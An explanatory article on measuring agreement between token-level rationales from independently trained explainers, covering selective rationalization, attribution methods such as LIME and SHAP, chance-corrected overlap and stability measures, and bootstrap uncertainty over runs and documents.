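# Do independently trained explainers agree on which input tokens matter?

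## What is a rationale, and what does it mean to train an explainer twice?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a label without an explanation. One common remedy is to mark the words on which the label supposedly rests. The marked words are called a rationale, and the procedure that marks them is called an explainer. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a rationale is more precisely a set of tokens. A mask represents this set as numbers, with a 1 for each selected token and a 0 for each of the others, and its density is the share of 1s. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls such rationales "highlight explanations" and notes that researchers have recently adapted the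 main techniques to decoder-only language models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a short hotel review as an example: "Great hotel with excellent location! The breakfast buffet is terrific. Service is wonderful." The review has sixteen tokens, counting its three punctuation marks. Suppose a team trains a sentiment classifier together with an explainer, then trains both again from another seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Both runs correctly label the review positive, but their masks differ.

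| | Selected tokens | Mask | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | great, hotel, excellent, location | 1101100000000000 | positive |
| Run B | great, hotel, is, terrific | 1100000001100000 | positive |

Each mask has a density of 4/16, and the two share half of their selected tokens. Someone who reads only run A's mask will think the location mattered, while someone who reads only run B's will think the breakfast did. The runs are hypothetical, but the situation is ordinary, and how to interpret it depends a good deal on the kind of explainer that produced the masks.

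### A generator and a predictor that learn together

In selective rationalization the explainer is a part of the classifier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the original version from two neural networks. The generator reads the whole review and outputs, for each token, a probability of selection; a random draw from these probabilities gives the mask $M = (m_1, \dots, m_l)$ for a review $X$ of $l$ tokens. The predictor (Lei and colleagues call it the encoder) receives only what the mask lets through,

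$$Z = M \odot X = (m_1x_1, \dots, m_lx_l),$$

and outputs the label. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication token by token, so a 0 in the mask blanks out the token in that position.

Nobody shows the generator any correct rationales during training. Its only guidance is a cost that the two networks minimise jointly over the training pairs of text $X$ and label $Y$:

$$\min_{\theta_g,\theta_p} \sum_{(X,Y)} \mathbb{E}_{M \sim g(X)}\big[\,L(Y, f_p(M \odot X)) + \Omega(M)\,\big], \qquad \Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

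Here $g$ is the generator and $f_p$ is the predictor, with weights $\theta_g$ and $\theta_p$. $L$ is the prediction loss. Lei and colleagues used squared error because their labels were beer ratings on a scale from 0 to 1; later classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which grows as the predictor gives less probability to the correct label. The first term of $\Omega$ penalises length, and the second penalises fragmentation by counting the switches between selected and unselected tokens. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all masks the generator might draw. Even sixteen tokens allow 65,536 masks, so training estimates the average from a few samples.

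The training objective favors a rationale that is short, coherent and sufficient on its own for the prediction. In one beer review with five stars for looks, Lei and colleagues give the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale.

In the hotel review, run A's mask selects four tokens and switches three times, and so does run B's, so the penalty for both is $\Omega = 4\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$. A mask of the four adjectives (great, excellent, terrific, wonderful) would switch seven times. With $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$, the ratio Lei and colleagues set for the beer reviews, the penalty is $18\lambda_1$ for the adjectives and $10\lambda_1$ for either of the other two masks. The penalty therefore discourages selecting scattered words but does not favor A or B over the other. The objective's only other term is the predictor's loss, so if each predictor reaches the same loss on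 its own four tokens, the objective is equal for the two solutions on this review.

Later systems keep this design and change the details. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a penalty that is now common, which replaces the charge per token with a charge for straying from a target density $s$:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - s \right| + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

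This makes it easier to compare runs, since the number of selected tokens stays roughly constant and mainly the choice of tokens varies. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) goes further and uses a generator with no random draw, which computes one mask per text under a fixed budget of tokens. The generator's weights still come from a training run with a seed.

### Scores for a finished model

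The other family, feature attribution, takes a classifier already trained to label full texts and, without changing it, scores each input token by its importance to the output.

The simplest scores come from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers that represent a token change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a gradient can be zero where the output has levelled off, even for a decisive feature. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, a vector of zeros) to the actual input, so that the scores sum to the difference in output between the two. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores a token by the change in the expected output when that token becomes known, averaged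 over all the orders in which the tokens could become known. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random words from the text many times and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation.

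Scores still have to be turned into a mask. The usual method keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and drops the rest, but *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) also tests the unbroken span of $k$ tokens with the highest total score. These two methods can produce different masks from the same model and the same scores. Suppose that the four adjectives in the hotel review score equally high and everything else scores near zero. The top four tokens are then the four adjectives, while the best span of four is "great hotel with excellent", so the two masks share half of their tokens.

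Some explainers fall between attribution and selective rationalization. Jain and colleagues score the tokens with one model, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train a second classifier only on those, so the second classifier is a predictor in the selective rationalization sense. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a method that explains an already trained model, as attribution does, but searches directly for a good mask.

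### What can differ between two runs

The phrase "training an explainer twice" fits the first family well and the second loosely. LIME fits a small linear model for every input, but integrated gradients trains nothing, so only the classifier can be retrained. Four things can change between one mask and the next.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random sampling | Trained model, input, method | LIME deletes other words; a generator draws another mask from the same probabilities |
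| The generator's seed | Data, architecture, the predictor's starting weights | The generator starts from other weights |
| The seed of the predictor, or of the model under explanation | Data, architecture, method | A team retrains the classifier and explains it in the same way |
| The method | Trained model, input | SHAP takes the place of LIME |

Sampling is the easiest of these to overlook. Gradients and integrated gradients involve no random step, so they return the same scores each time for the same network and input. LIME does sample randomly. Ribeiro and colleagues called it "fairly robust to sampling noise", but three years later *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) listed sampling around the input among the sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not ignore. SHAP is random because exact scores are impractical to compute for texts of normal length, so the software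 has to approximate them. An exact score for one token of the hotel review would need all 32,768 subsets of the other fifteen tokens, and that number doubles with every token added.

An example from tabular data, rather than text, shows how much this can matter. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use SHAP to explain why a credit model turned down a loan applicant. On one run, the three most important features were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. When they ran SHAP again on the same trained model and applicant, the top three were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model rejected the applicant with high confidence both times. To find out where such differences come from, they give the model and the explainer separate seeds and vary one while holding the other fixed. They acknowledge that this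 separation is imperfect, because the explainer seed controls which background records stand in for missing features but not every random choice inside SHAP.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the standard arrangement for generators, which also involves sampling. The generator gives each token a probability, then samples a rationale from these probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, two independent draws disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% at $p = 0.9$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$. A comparison of two trained generators should therefore make the selection deterministic, for instance by selecting every token with probability above one half. Otherwise it will count sampling noise as a difference between the generators.

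The two seeds in the table are hard to vary separately in selective rationalization. With attribution, a researcher can freeze the classifier and rerun only the explainer. But in selective rationalization, the predictor trains on the text its generator selects, so changing the generator's initial weights produces a different predictor, even if the predictor's own initial weights stay the same. *MGR* comes closest to isolating the generator, since Liu and colleagues train several generators with different initial weights alongside one shared predictor. However, sharing a predictor means that the generators are not independent. Two independently trained explainers of this family are normally two complete systems, so their masks belong to different predictors.

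When attributions are compared across model seeds, one question is whether the retrained classifier is really a different model. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal attributions, even if their weights differ. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement. So if integrated gradients highlight different tokens after retraining, and both networks represent tokens by the same vectors, the networks compute different functions. They may still agree on the label of every review in the test set, because that is a much weaker condition than equal outputs on all inputs.

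### Faithfulness, plausibility and the guarantee of exclusion

Plausibility and faithfulness are two standards for judging a rationale that are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this explainer because they would learn to distrust predictions where punctuation is highlighted, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter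 of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

By this standard, some well-known results are only about plausibility. Lei and colleagues found that 96% of the words their best generator selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that human annotators had tagged as about appearance. This is good evidence that the rationales look sensible, but it doesn't show whether another run would have picked the same words from those sentences. Similarly, both hotel masks look reasonable, and rereading the review won't show which of them is faithful to its model.

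Selective rationalization has a faithfulness advantage by design, because a token outside the mask contributes nothing to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this "certification of exclusion". In run A, the predictor never received the word "terrific", so the word cannot have affected the prediction. Attribution offers no such guarantee, because the classifier reads the full text and a token with a low score may still have had an effect.

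The certificate establishes only that the predictor did not see the excluded words. The predictor in run A may well have ignored "hotel", even though its mask selects that word. The certificate also does not cover the generator, which reads the entire review before selecting anything, so "terrific" could have affected the label indirectly by influencing which other words run A selected. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested one version of this problem, in which the pattern of selected positions indicates the label regardless of the words. They trained a separate classifier to recover the decisions of a system of Lei and colleagues' type from the masks alone. It was right 69% of the time on film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. The masks therefore contained information about the decisions that the predictor could have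 used, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that it did.

Liu and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that a rationale can be faithful to the predictor without being faithful to the data, meaning the connection between text and label that exists apart from any particular model. The certificate covers only faithfulness to the predictor, and only for one predictor at a time. Run A's certificate rules out "terrific" as an input to run A's predictor, and run B's rules out "location" as an input to run B's. Both certificates hold, and neither restricts what a third generator, trained on the same reviews from a new seed, would select.

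## How is the overlap between two rationales measured, and how much would chance produce?

Runs A and B share two of their four selected tokens on the hotel review. Two random masks of four tokens on a sixteen-token review would share one token on average, and about 24% of such pairs would share two or more, so one short review isn't enough to distinguish agreement from chance.

Suppose a review has 100 tokens, runs A and B select 10 each, and 5 tokens are in both masks. Then 5 tokens are only in A's mask, 5 are only in B's, and 85 are in neither. For these counts, common measures of overlap give scores from 0.33 to 0.90.

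### Counting shared tokens

Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the text, $a$ and $b$ the sizes of the two masks, and $r$ the number of tokens in both.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction (both masks of size $k$) | $r/k$ | 0.50 |
| Jaccard overlap | $r/(a+b-r)$ | 0.33 |
| F1, or Dice | $2r/(a+b)$ | 0.50 |
| Raw agreement | $(n-a-b+2r)/n$ | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | raw agreement, corrected for chance | 0.44 |

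The shared fraction is the easiest measure to interpret. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call it "feature agreement" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They chose it after interviewing 25 data scientists, 21 of whom described the set of top features as the most critical information in an explanation. But it needs masks of equal size, because if one mask has 10 tokens and the other has 20, it is unclear which number to divide by.

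Jaccard and F1 don't depend on which mask is treated as the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If B is the reference, precision is the share of A's tokens that are also in B, and recall is the share of B's tokens that are also in A. Reversing the roles of A and B swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can compare two runs even when there is no reason to treat either as correct. When the masks are the same size, F1 is the fraction of each mask's tokens that are also in the other.

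For a single pair of masks, Jaccard and F1 can each be calculated from the other, since $J = F/(2-F)$. This conversion doesn't generally work for averages over documents. If two runs share half of their tokens in every document, the average F1 is 0.50 and the average Jaccard is 0.33. If they agree perfectly on half of the documents and share nothing on the rest, both averages are 0.50. Converting a published average Jaccard exactly into an average F1 therefore requires the values for each document.

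Some measures give a score above zero even when two rationales share no tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) define one such measure, agreement@k, in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. It takes every token that at least one explainer puts in its top $k$ and averages the share of explainers that put it there. With two explainers, a shared token counts 1 and an unshared token counts 0.5, so two masks with no tokens in common score 0.5. The example, with 5 shared tokens and 10 unshared, scores $(5 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5)/15 = 0.67$.

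All of these measures count only exact token matches. If run A selects "excellent" and run B selects "terrific", this counts as much of a disagreement as if run B had selected "the". A near miss, such as a phrase that starts one word later, also earns no credit. Feature selection, the practice of choosing which columns of a data table a model should use, has a similar problem when columns carry nearly the same information. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses that problem. A reader who wants to know which words a predictor received needs exact matches, but someone who only wants to know whether both runs relied on praise may not.

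### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of tokens on which two masks make the same decision, including the 85 that both leave out. It is 0.90 here, but two masks of 10 tokens with nothing in common would still score 0.80, because both leave out the other 80 of the 100 tokens. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of ways to measure agreement between people who label text, illustrates this problem with a case where 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

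The standard correction asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two coders achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Here $A_o$ is the raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which Cohen's kappa estimates from how often each coder uses each label. Each mask in the example has a density of 0.1, so two independent masks would both select a token with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ and both leave it out with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Therefore $A_e = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82$ and $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$.

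For two masks of equal size the formula becomes much simpler. Let $d = k/n$ be the density and $s = r/k$ the shared fraction. The masks disagree on $2(k-r)$ tokens, so $A_o = 1 - 2d(1-s)$. The expected agreement is $d^2 + (1-d)^2 = 1 - 2d(1-d)$. Substituting both gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2d(1-d) - 2d(1-s)}{2d(1-d)} = \frac{s-d}{1-d}.$$

The shared fraction expected by chance equals the density. If run B picks 10 tokens at random, each has a 10% chance of being among run A's 10, so the two masks share $k^2/n = 1$ token on average. Kappa rescales the shared fraction so that this chance average scores 0 and identical masks still score 1. Masks with no tokens in common score below zero, $-0.11$ at this density.

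The correction depends on what "random" means, even within this family of coefficients. Artstein and Poesio also describe a coefficient, S, which assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. For masks, this means random explainers that select half of the text on average. S gives 0.80 for the example, but it also gives 0.60 for two masks of 10 tokens that share nothing, so it is unsuitable for sparse rationales.

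The uncorrected measures depend heavily on density. The table below gives the chance value of Jaccard at several densities, using $d/(2-d)$, a close approximation for long texts. The last column gives kappa for two masks that share half of their tokens, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33 in every row.

| Density | Jaccard of random masks | Kappa when half of the tokens are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.47 |
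| 10% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.33 is thus fairly good agreement when each mask selects a tenth of the text, but chance alone would produce about that much overlap when each selects half. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports the Jaccard overlap of the top 25% of tokens without correcting for chance, which would produce an overlap of about 0.14 (closer to 0.15 for a text of 20 tokens). When masks select 25% of tokens, a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 corresponds to a shared fraction of two thirds and a kappa of 0.56.

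Selecting a fixed number of tokens creates a related problem, because density then varies with the length of the text. Kamp and colleagues call this "sentence length bias". Their test sentences, pairs of short statements, average 21 tokens, of which human annotators highlighted about four. Random masks of 4 tokens out of 21 have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.11, compared with about 0.31 for random masks of 10. Kamp and colleagues also report that Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length in their data. In a sentence of 15 tokens, two masks of 11 would have to share at least 7. Choosing $k$ separately for each input is one response, but comparing the results still requires a measure corrected for chance.

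Pooling tokens across documents can also undo the correction for chance. Suppose two explainers select tokens at random, but both take 50 of 100 in one review and 10 of 100 in another. Their expected overlaps are 25 and 1, which give a kappa of 0 for each review. If a researcher joins the two reviews into one text of 200 tokens, each mask selects 60 tokens, the expected overlap is 26, and kappa is 0.19, even though the explainers agree only about how much to select from each review. Computing kappa for each document and then averaging avoids this.

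### Scattered words and unbroken spans

So far "random" has meant that every set of 10 tokens is equally likely. Under this null model, the probability of sharing exactly $r$ tokens is

$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. Kuncheva (2007) used it in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* to find the overlap that chance would produce between two sets of columns. In the example, a third of random pairs share nothing, about 41% share one token, and only 0.07% share five or more. By this standard an overlap of five in a single review is already strong evidence against chance.

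But many rationales consist of phrases, because fragmentation penalties and span-based selection favor them. Suppose each mask is a single span of 10 tokens at a random position. To simplify the arithmetic, let a span that runs past the last token continue at the first. Two spans then share five or more tokens if their starting points are at most five positions apart. This is true of 11 of the 100 possible offsets (five in each direction, plus zero), so the probability is 11%. If spans cannot wrap around, it is 11.7%.

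The average overlap on the circle is still exactly one token, because spans miss each other 81% of the time but usually share several tokens when they meet. The average is the same for masks of any shape. If one mask rotates through all $n$ positions, each of its tokens lands on each token of the other mask exactly once, so the average overlap is $ab/n$. Kappa is therefore 0.44 for the example whether the masks are scattered or unbroken, but chance produces a value at least that high more than 150 times as often when they are unbroken.

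The difference between scattered masks and spans matters less when the overlap is averaged over many documents. The standard deviation of the overlap is about 0.9 tokens for scattered masks and 2.4 for spans, so the standard errors of the average over 200 independent documents are about 0.06 and 0.17. An average overlap of five tokens would be far outside the range expected by chance in either case.

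Two explainers can overlap more than random masks would because both favor the same kinds of tokens or positions, and collecting more documents does not remove this effect. Suppose half of the 100 tokens are punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of", which neither explainer ever selects. Random 10-token masks on the other 50 tokens share two tokens on average, and kappa on those 50 tokens is 0.375 instead of 0.44. A shared preference for certain positions can have a larger effect. If both explainers always pick their 10 tokens at random from the first 20, they share five on average, which is the entire overlap in the example, without any agreement about which words matter in a particular review.

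Whether the null model should include habits shared by both runs, such as a preference for opening sentences, depends on what the overlap is meant to measure. The model can leave them out if the question is whether two masks would look alike to a reader, since shared habits are part of that similarity. It has to include them if the question is whether the two runs respond in the same way to the content of each review. One way to include them is to compare run A's mask for one review with run B's mask for another of the same length, so that only habits unrelated to the particular review can produce overlap.

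### When the explainer returns scores

Attribution methods score every token, and a mask of the top 10 tokens discards most of that information. Comparing the scores directly is rarely sensible across methods. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's scores measure different things. Comparing ranks avoids the problem of scale. But if tokens are ranked only by the size of their scores, the ranking loses the sign, which shows whether a token counts for or against the label. Krishna and colleagues have separate measures for agreement on signs.

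Kendall's rank correlation is the share of token pairs that the two explainers put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Both are 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for random ones. However, they give as much weight to the order of the two least important tokens as to the order of the top two. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, of which only 45 pair two of the top 10 tokens. If two explainers rank the top 10 identically and the other 90 at random, Kendall's correlation averages 0.19, although a reader who sees only the top 10 would find no difference.

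Rank-biased overlap puts more weight on the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, with search engine results as one application. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give a definition equivalent to

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

where $d$ is now a depth in the ranking and $A_d$ is the number of tokens that the two top-$d$ lists share, divided by $d$. The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall with depth. At $p = 0.9$, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight.

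Three hypothetical pairs of rankings show how much these measures can differ. In each pair, the tokens in only one explainer's top 10 rank immediately below the other explainer's top 10, and both explainers rank the remaining tokens in the same order.

| Top 10 of the two explainers | Shared fraction | Kendall | RBO at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share five tokens, in ranks 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
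| Share five tokens, in ranks 6 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Share no tokens | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The top-10 masks in the last row share no tokens, yet Kendall's correlation is 0.96 and Spearman's is 0.99 because the two explainers agree on the order of the 80 tokens outside both masks. Rank-biased overlap distinguishes all three cases, including the two pairs that share half of their tokens, which every mask-based measure treats as equal.

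Dragnev notes that rank-biased overlap is hard to interpret without a reference value for independent rankings. Random orders of the same $n$ tokens have an expected value of $(1-p^n)/(n(1-p))$, which for 100 tokens is 0.10 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.63 at $p = 0.99$. Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/n$, with $n$ the number of features, which gives an expected value near 0.63 by chance even for long rankings. They therefore compare their results with those from randomized rankings instead of with zero.

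Tied scores can also distort measured overlap. Sparse explainers may give dozens of tokens a score of exactly zero, and a mask amounts to a ranking with only two groups of tied tokens. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document identifier inflates the similarity of search results, because tied documents then appear in the same order in both rankings. Leaving tied tokens in reading order would inflate the similarity of explanations in the same way. Their remedies include a version of the measure that averages over all ways to break the ties, and another that corrects for the information lost through ties.

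### More than two runs

With $M$ runs there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and the simplest summary is the average of a pairwise measure. Kuncheva proposed this for feature selection. Her index for a pair subtracts the expected overlap $k^2/n$ from the observed one and divides by the largest possible difference:

$$I(A,B) = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $k$ turns this into $(s-d)/(1-d)$, so Kuncheva's index equals Cohen's kappa for two masks of equal size. Using ten random orderings of features, Kuncheva found that average Jaccard overlap rose as the selected sets grew, while the average of her index stayed near zero.

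Kuncheva's index is not defined for masks of different sizes. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of stability and found none that had all five properties they considered essential, including a correction for chance and the ability to handle sets of unequal size. (Two years earlier, Nogueira and Brown (2016) had proposed Pearson's correlation in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*; applied to two masks of equal size, it again equals kappa.) The 2018 index starts from how consistently the runs treat each token. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that select token $t$, the index is

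$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average size of a mask. The variance $s_t^2$ is zero when all runs select the token or all leave it out. The denominator is the average variance that random masks of the same sizes would produce.

In the example, the ten tokens on which A and B disagree each have $\hat p_t = 0.5$ and $s_t^2 = 0.5$, so the average variance over the text is 0.05. The denominator is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the index is $1 - 0.05/0.09 = 0.44$, as before. If run B instead selects 20 tokens, including all 10 of run A's, Jaccard is 0.50, F1 is 0.67, kappa is 0.62 and the stability index is 0.61. Kappa and the stability index differ slightly because kappa estimates chance from each mask's own density, while the stability index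 uses the average of the two densities.

Nogueira and colleagues proved that their index equals Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several coders, when there are only two labels. The related Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement and can handle missing judgements, which is useful if some runs cut long texts off early. According to the user guide for GATE, a toolkit for processing text, alpha differs only slightly from the kappa for several coders when the labels are unordered categories. For complete masks, alpha is higher by $(1-\hat\Phi)/(Mn)$, which raises the value in the example from 0.444 to 0.447. Any of these coefficients suits masks of the same text, provided that researchers state which one they use.

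A bigger problem is that different patterns of overlap can have the same average. Suppose four runs each select 10 of 100 tokens. In one case, all four select the same five tokens, and each adds five that no other run selects, so every pair shares five. In another, three runs are identical and the fourth shares no tokens with them. Both cases have an average overlap of five tokens and a stability index of 0.44, but the first suggests a common core with variable additions, while the second suggests one stray run or two competing solutions, one of them rarer. A study should therefore report the overlap for every pair alongside the average.

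Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The example's value of 0.44 is just inside the range they label "intermediate to good". The cut-offs are conventions that don't depend on what a rationale is for, so the number is more informative than the label.

### How certain is an average over pairs?

Five runs produce ten pairs, but the ten overlaps are not independent measurements, because each run takes part in four pairs. If one run went badly, four of the ten overlaps would be low for the same reason. Hwang and colleagues make the same point about the ten pairs in their experiments.

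A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let the overlap between runs $i$ and $j$ be $\mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$, where $u_i$ describes how typical run $i$ is and $e_{ij}$ is noise specific to the pair. The variance of the average over all pairs is

$$\frac{4}{M}\sigma_u^2 + \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sigma_e^2.$$

A researcher who treats the pairs as independent would divide the variance of one pair, $2\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2$, by the number of pairs. For five runs this gives $0.2\sigma_u^2 + 0.1\sigma_e^2$, but the correct value is $0.8\sigma_u^2 + 0.1\sigma_e^2$. If differences between runs dominate, the researcher's standard error is about half as large as it should be.

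Documents are a further source of uncertainty. Every pair of runs explains the same documents, so an unusually easy set of reviews raises all ten overlaps together. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing from the existing data with replacement. Here it has to draw both documents and runs:

1. Compute the chance-corrected overlap for every document and every pair of runs.
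2. Draw as many documents as there are in the test set, with replacement, and separately draw $M$ runs with replacement.
3. Weight each overlap by how often its document and its two runs came up. If a document came up twice, run 1 three times and run 2 once, their overlap on that document counts $2 \times 3 \times 1 = 6$ times.
4. Take the weighted average, repeat a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

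In step 3, the program must not compare a run with itself, because the overlap would be perfect. With five runs, two draws pick the same run a fifth of the time, and counting those comparisons would raise an average kappa of 0.44 to about 0.56.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) shows that resampling only seeds or only test examples can make a difference look more significant than resampling both. The paper introduces 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from different seeds, and a bootstrap that resamples both seeds and test examples. In an experiment comparing two ways to reduce gender bias, resampling both gave a p-value of 0.132, so the difference could easily be noise. Resampling only the examples gave 0.053, and resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which most readers would take as firm evidence. The experiment compared scores of individual models, but the same issue arises when measuring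 overlap between pairs of rationales.

The method is approximate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for data with two crossed factors, and reports that resampling both factors independently tends to overstate the variance slightly. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this approach remains reasonable for very unbalanced tables. These results are for tables with one value for each combination of row and column, so they extend to pairs of runs only by analogy. Having few runs is probably a more serious limitation, because five runs can be resampled in only 126 distinct ways, however many documents there are. Nogueira and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for their index. In simulations with 100 runs, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. The interval treats the tokens as fixed,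 so it applies only to the document it was computed from.

### Overlap with a third mask

Studies of rationales often report how well each run matches a human annotation, and leave out how well the runs match each other. The published numbers still put a limit on the missing one. Let $H$ be the human mask. The tokens that A shares with $H$ and the tokens that B shares with $H$ all lie inside $H$, so together they cannot cover more than $|H|$ distinct tokens:

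$$|A \cap H| + |B \cap H| - |A \cap B \cap H| \le |H|.$$

The tokens in all three masks are among those in both A and B, so $|A \cap B| \ge |A \cap B \cap H|$. Combining the two gives

$$|A \cap B| \ge |A \cap H| + |B \cap H| - |H|.$$

Suppose all three masks have 10 tokens and each run shares 8 with the human annotation. Then the two runs share at least 6 tokens with each other, and their kappa is at least 0.56. If each run shares only 5 tokens with the annotation, the two runs may share none. The inequality also holds for averages. When the three masks for each document are equal in size, two runs with an average F1 of 0.80 against human masks must have an average shared fraction of at least 0.60.

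The bound depends on the size of $H$ as well as on how closely each run matches it. If annotators mark 20 tokens and each run selects 10 of them, both runs have perfect precision, but the bound is $10 + 10 - 20 = 0$, because one run may have selected the first half of the annotation and the other the second half. The beer reviews of Lei and colleagues are a case of this kind, since the annotators tagged whole sentences. The generator's precision is 96%, but two such generators could still overlap little or not at all if the tagged sentences are long enough.

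The inequality also limits how accurate two runs can be when they disagree. In the example, A and B share five tokens, so their overlaps with any third mask of 10 tokens add up to at most 15, and they cannot both match it on 8 tokens. This holds whether the third mask comes from an annotator, another run, or an ideal method that identifies exactly the 10 tokens a prediction depends on. Agreement between runs, however, does not guarantee accuracy. A and B can be identical and share nothing with $H$, much as two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong, a comparison Artstein and Poesio use.

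## Does the disagreement come from the explainer or from the model it explains?

A kappa of 0.44 between two runs' masks doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the explainer or the classifier. If both runs explain the same trained classifier, the masks differ because the explainer samples at random, and a larger sample should bring them closer. If the classifier also differs between runs, each mask may be accurate for its own classifier, and more sampling won't make them agree.

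### Two seeds, varied one at a time

To separate the two causes, a researcher can seed the classifier and the explainer separately and try every combination of seeds. Suppose masks A and B of the hotel review come from an attribution method that samples at random, such as LIME. The researcher trains two classifiers with different seeds and explains each one with explainer seeds 1 and 2.

| What drives the disagreement | Classifier 1 (seeds 1, 2) | Classifier 2 (seeds 1, 2) |
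|---|---|---|
| The classifier | A, A | B, B |
| The explainer | A, B | A, B |
| The combination of the two | A, B | B, A |

Rerunning the whole pipeline changes both seeds at once, so it compares classifier 1 under seed 1 with classifier 2 under seed 2. In the first two rows, the result changes from A to B, but for opposite reasons. In the third row, the result is A both times, so the pipeline looks stable even though it isn't.

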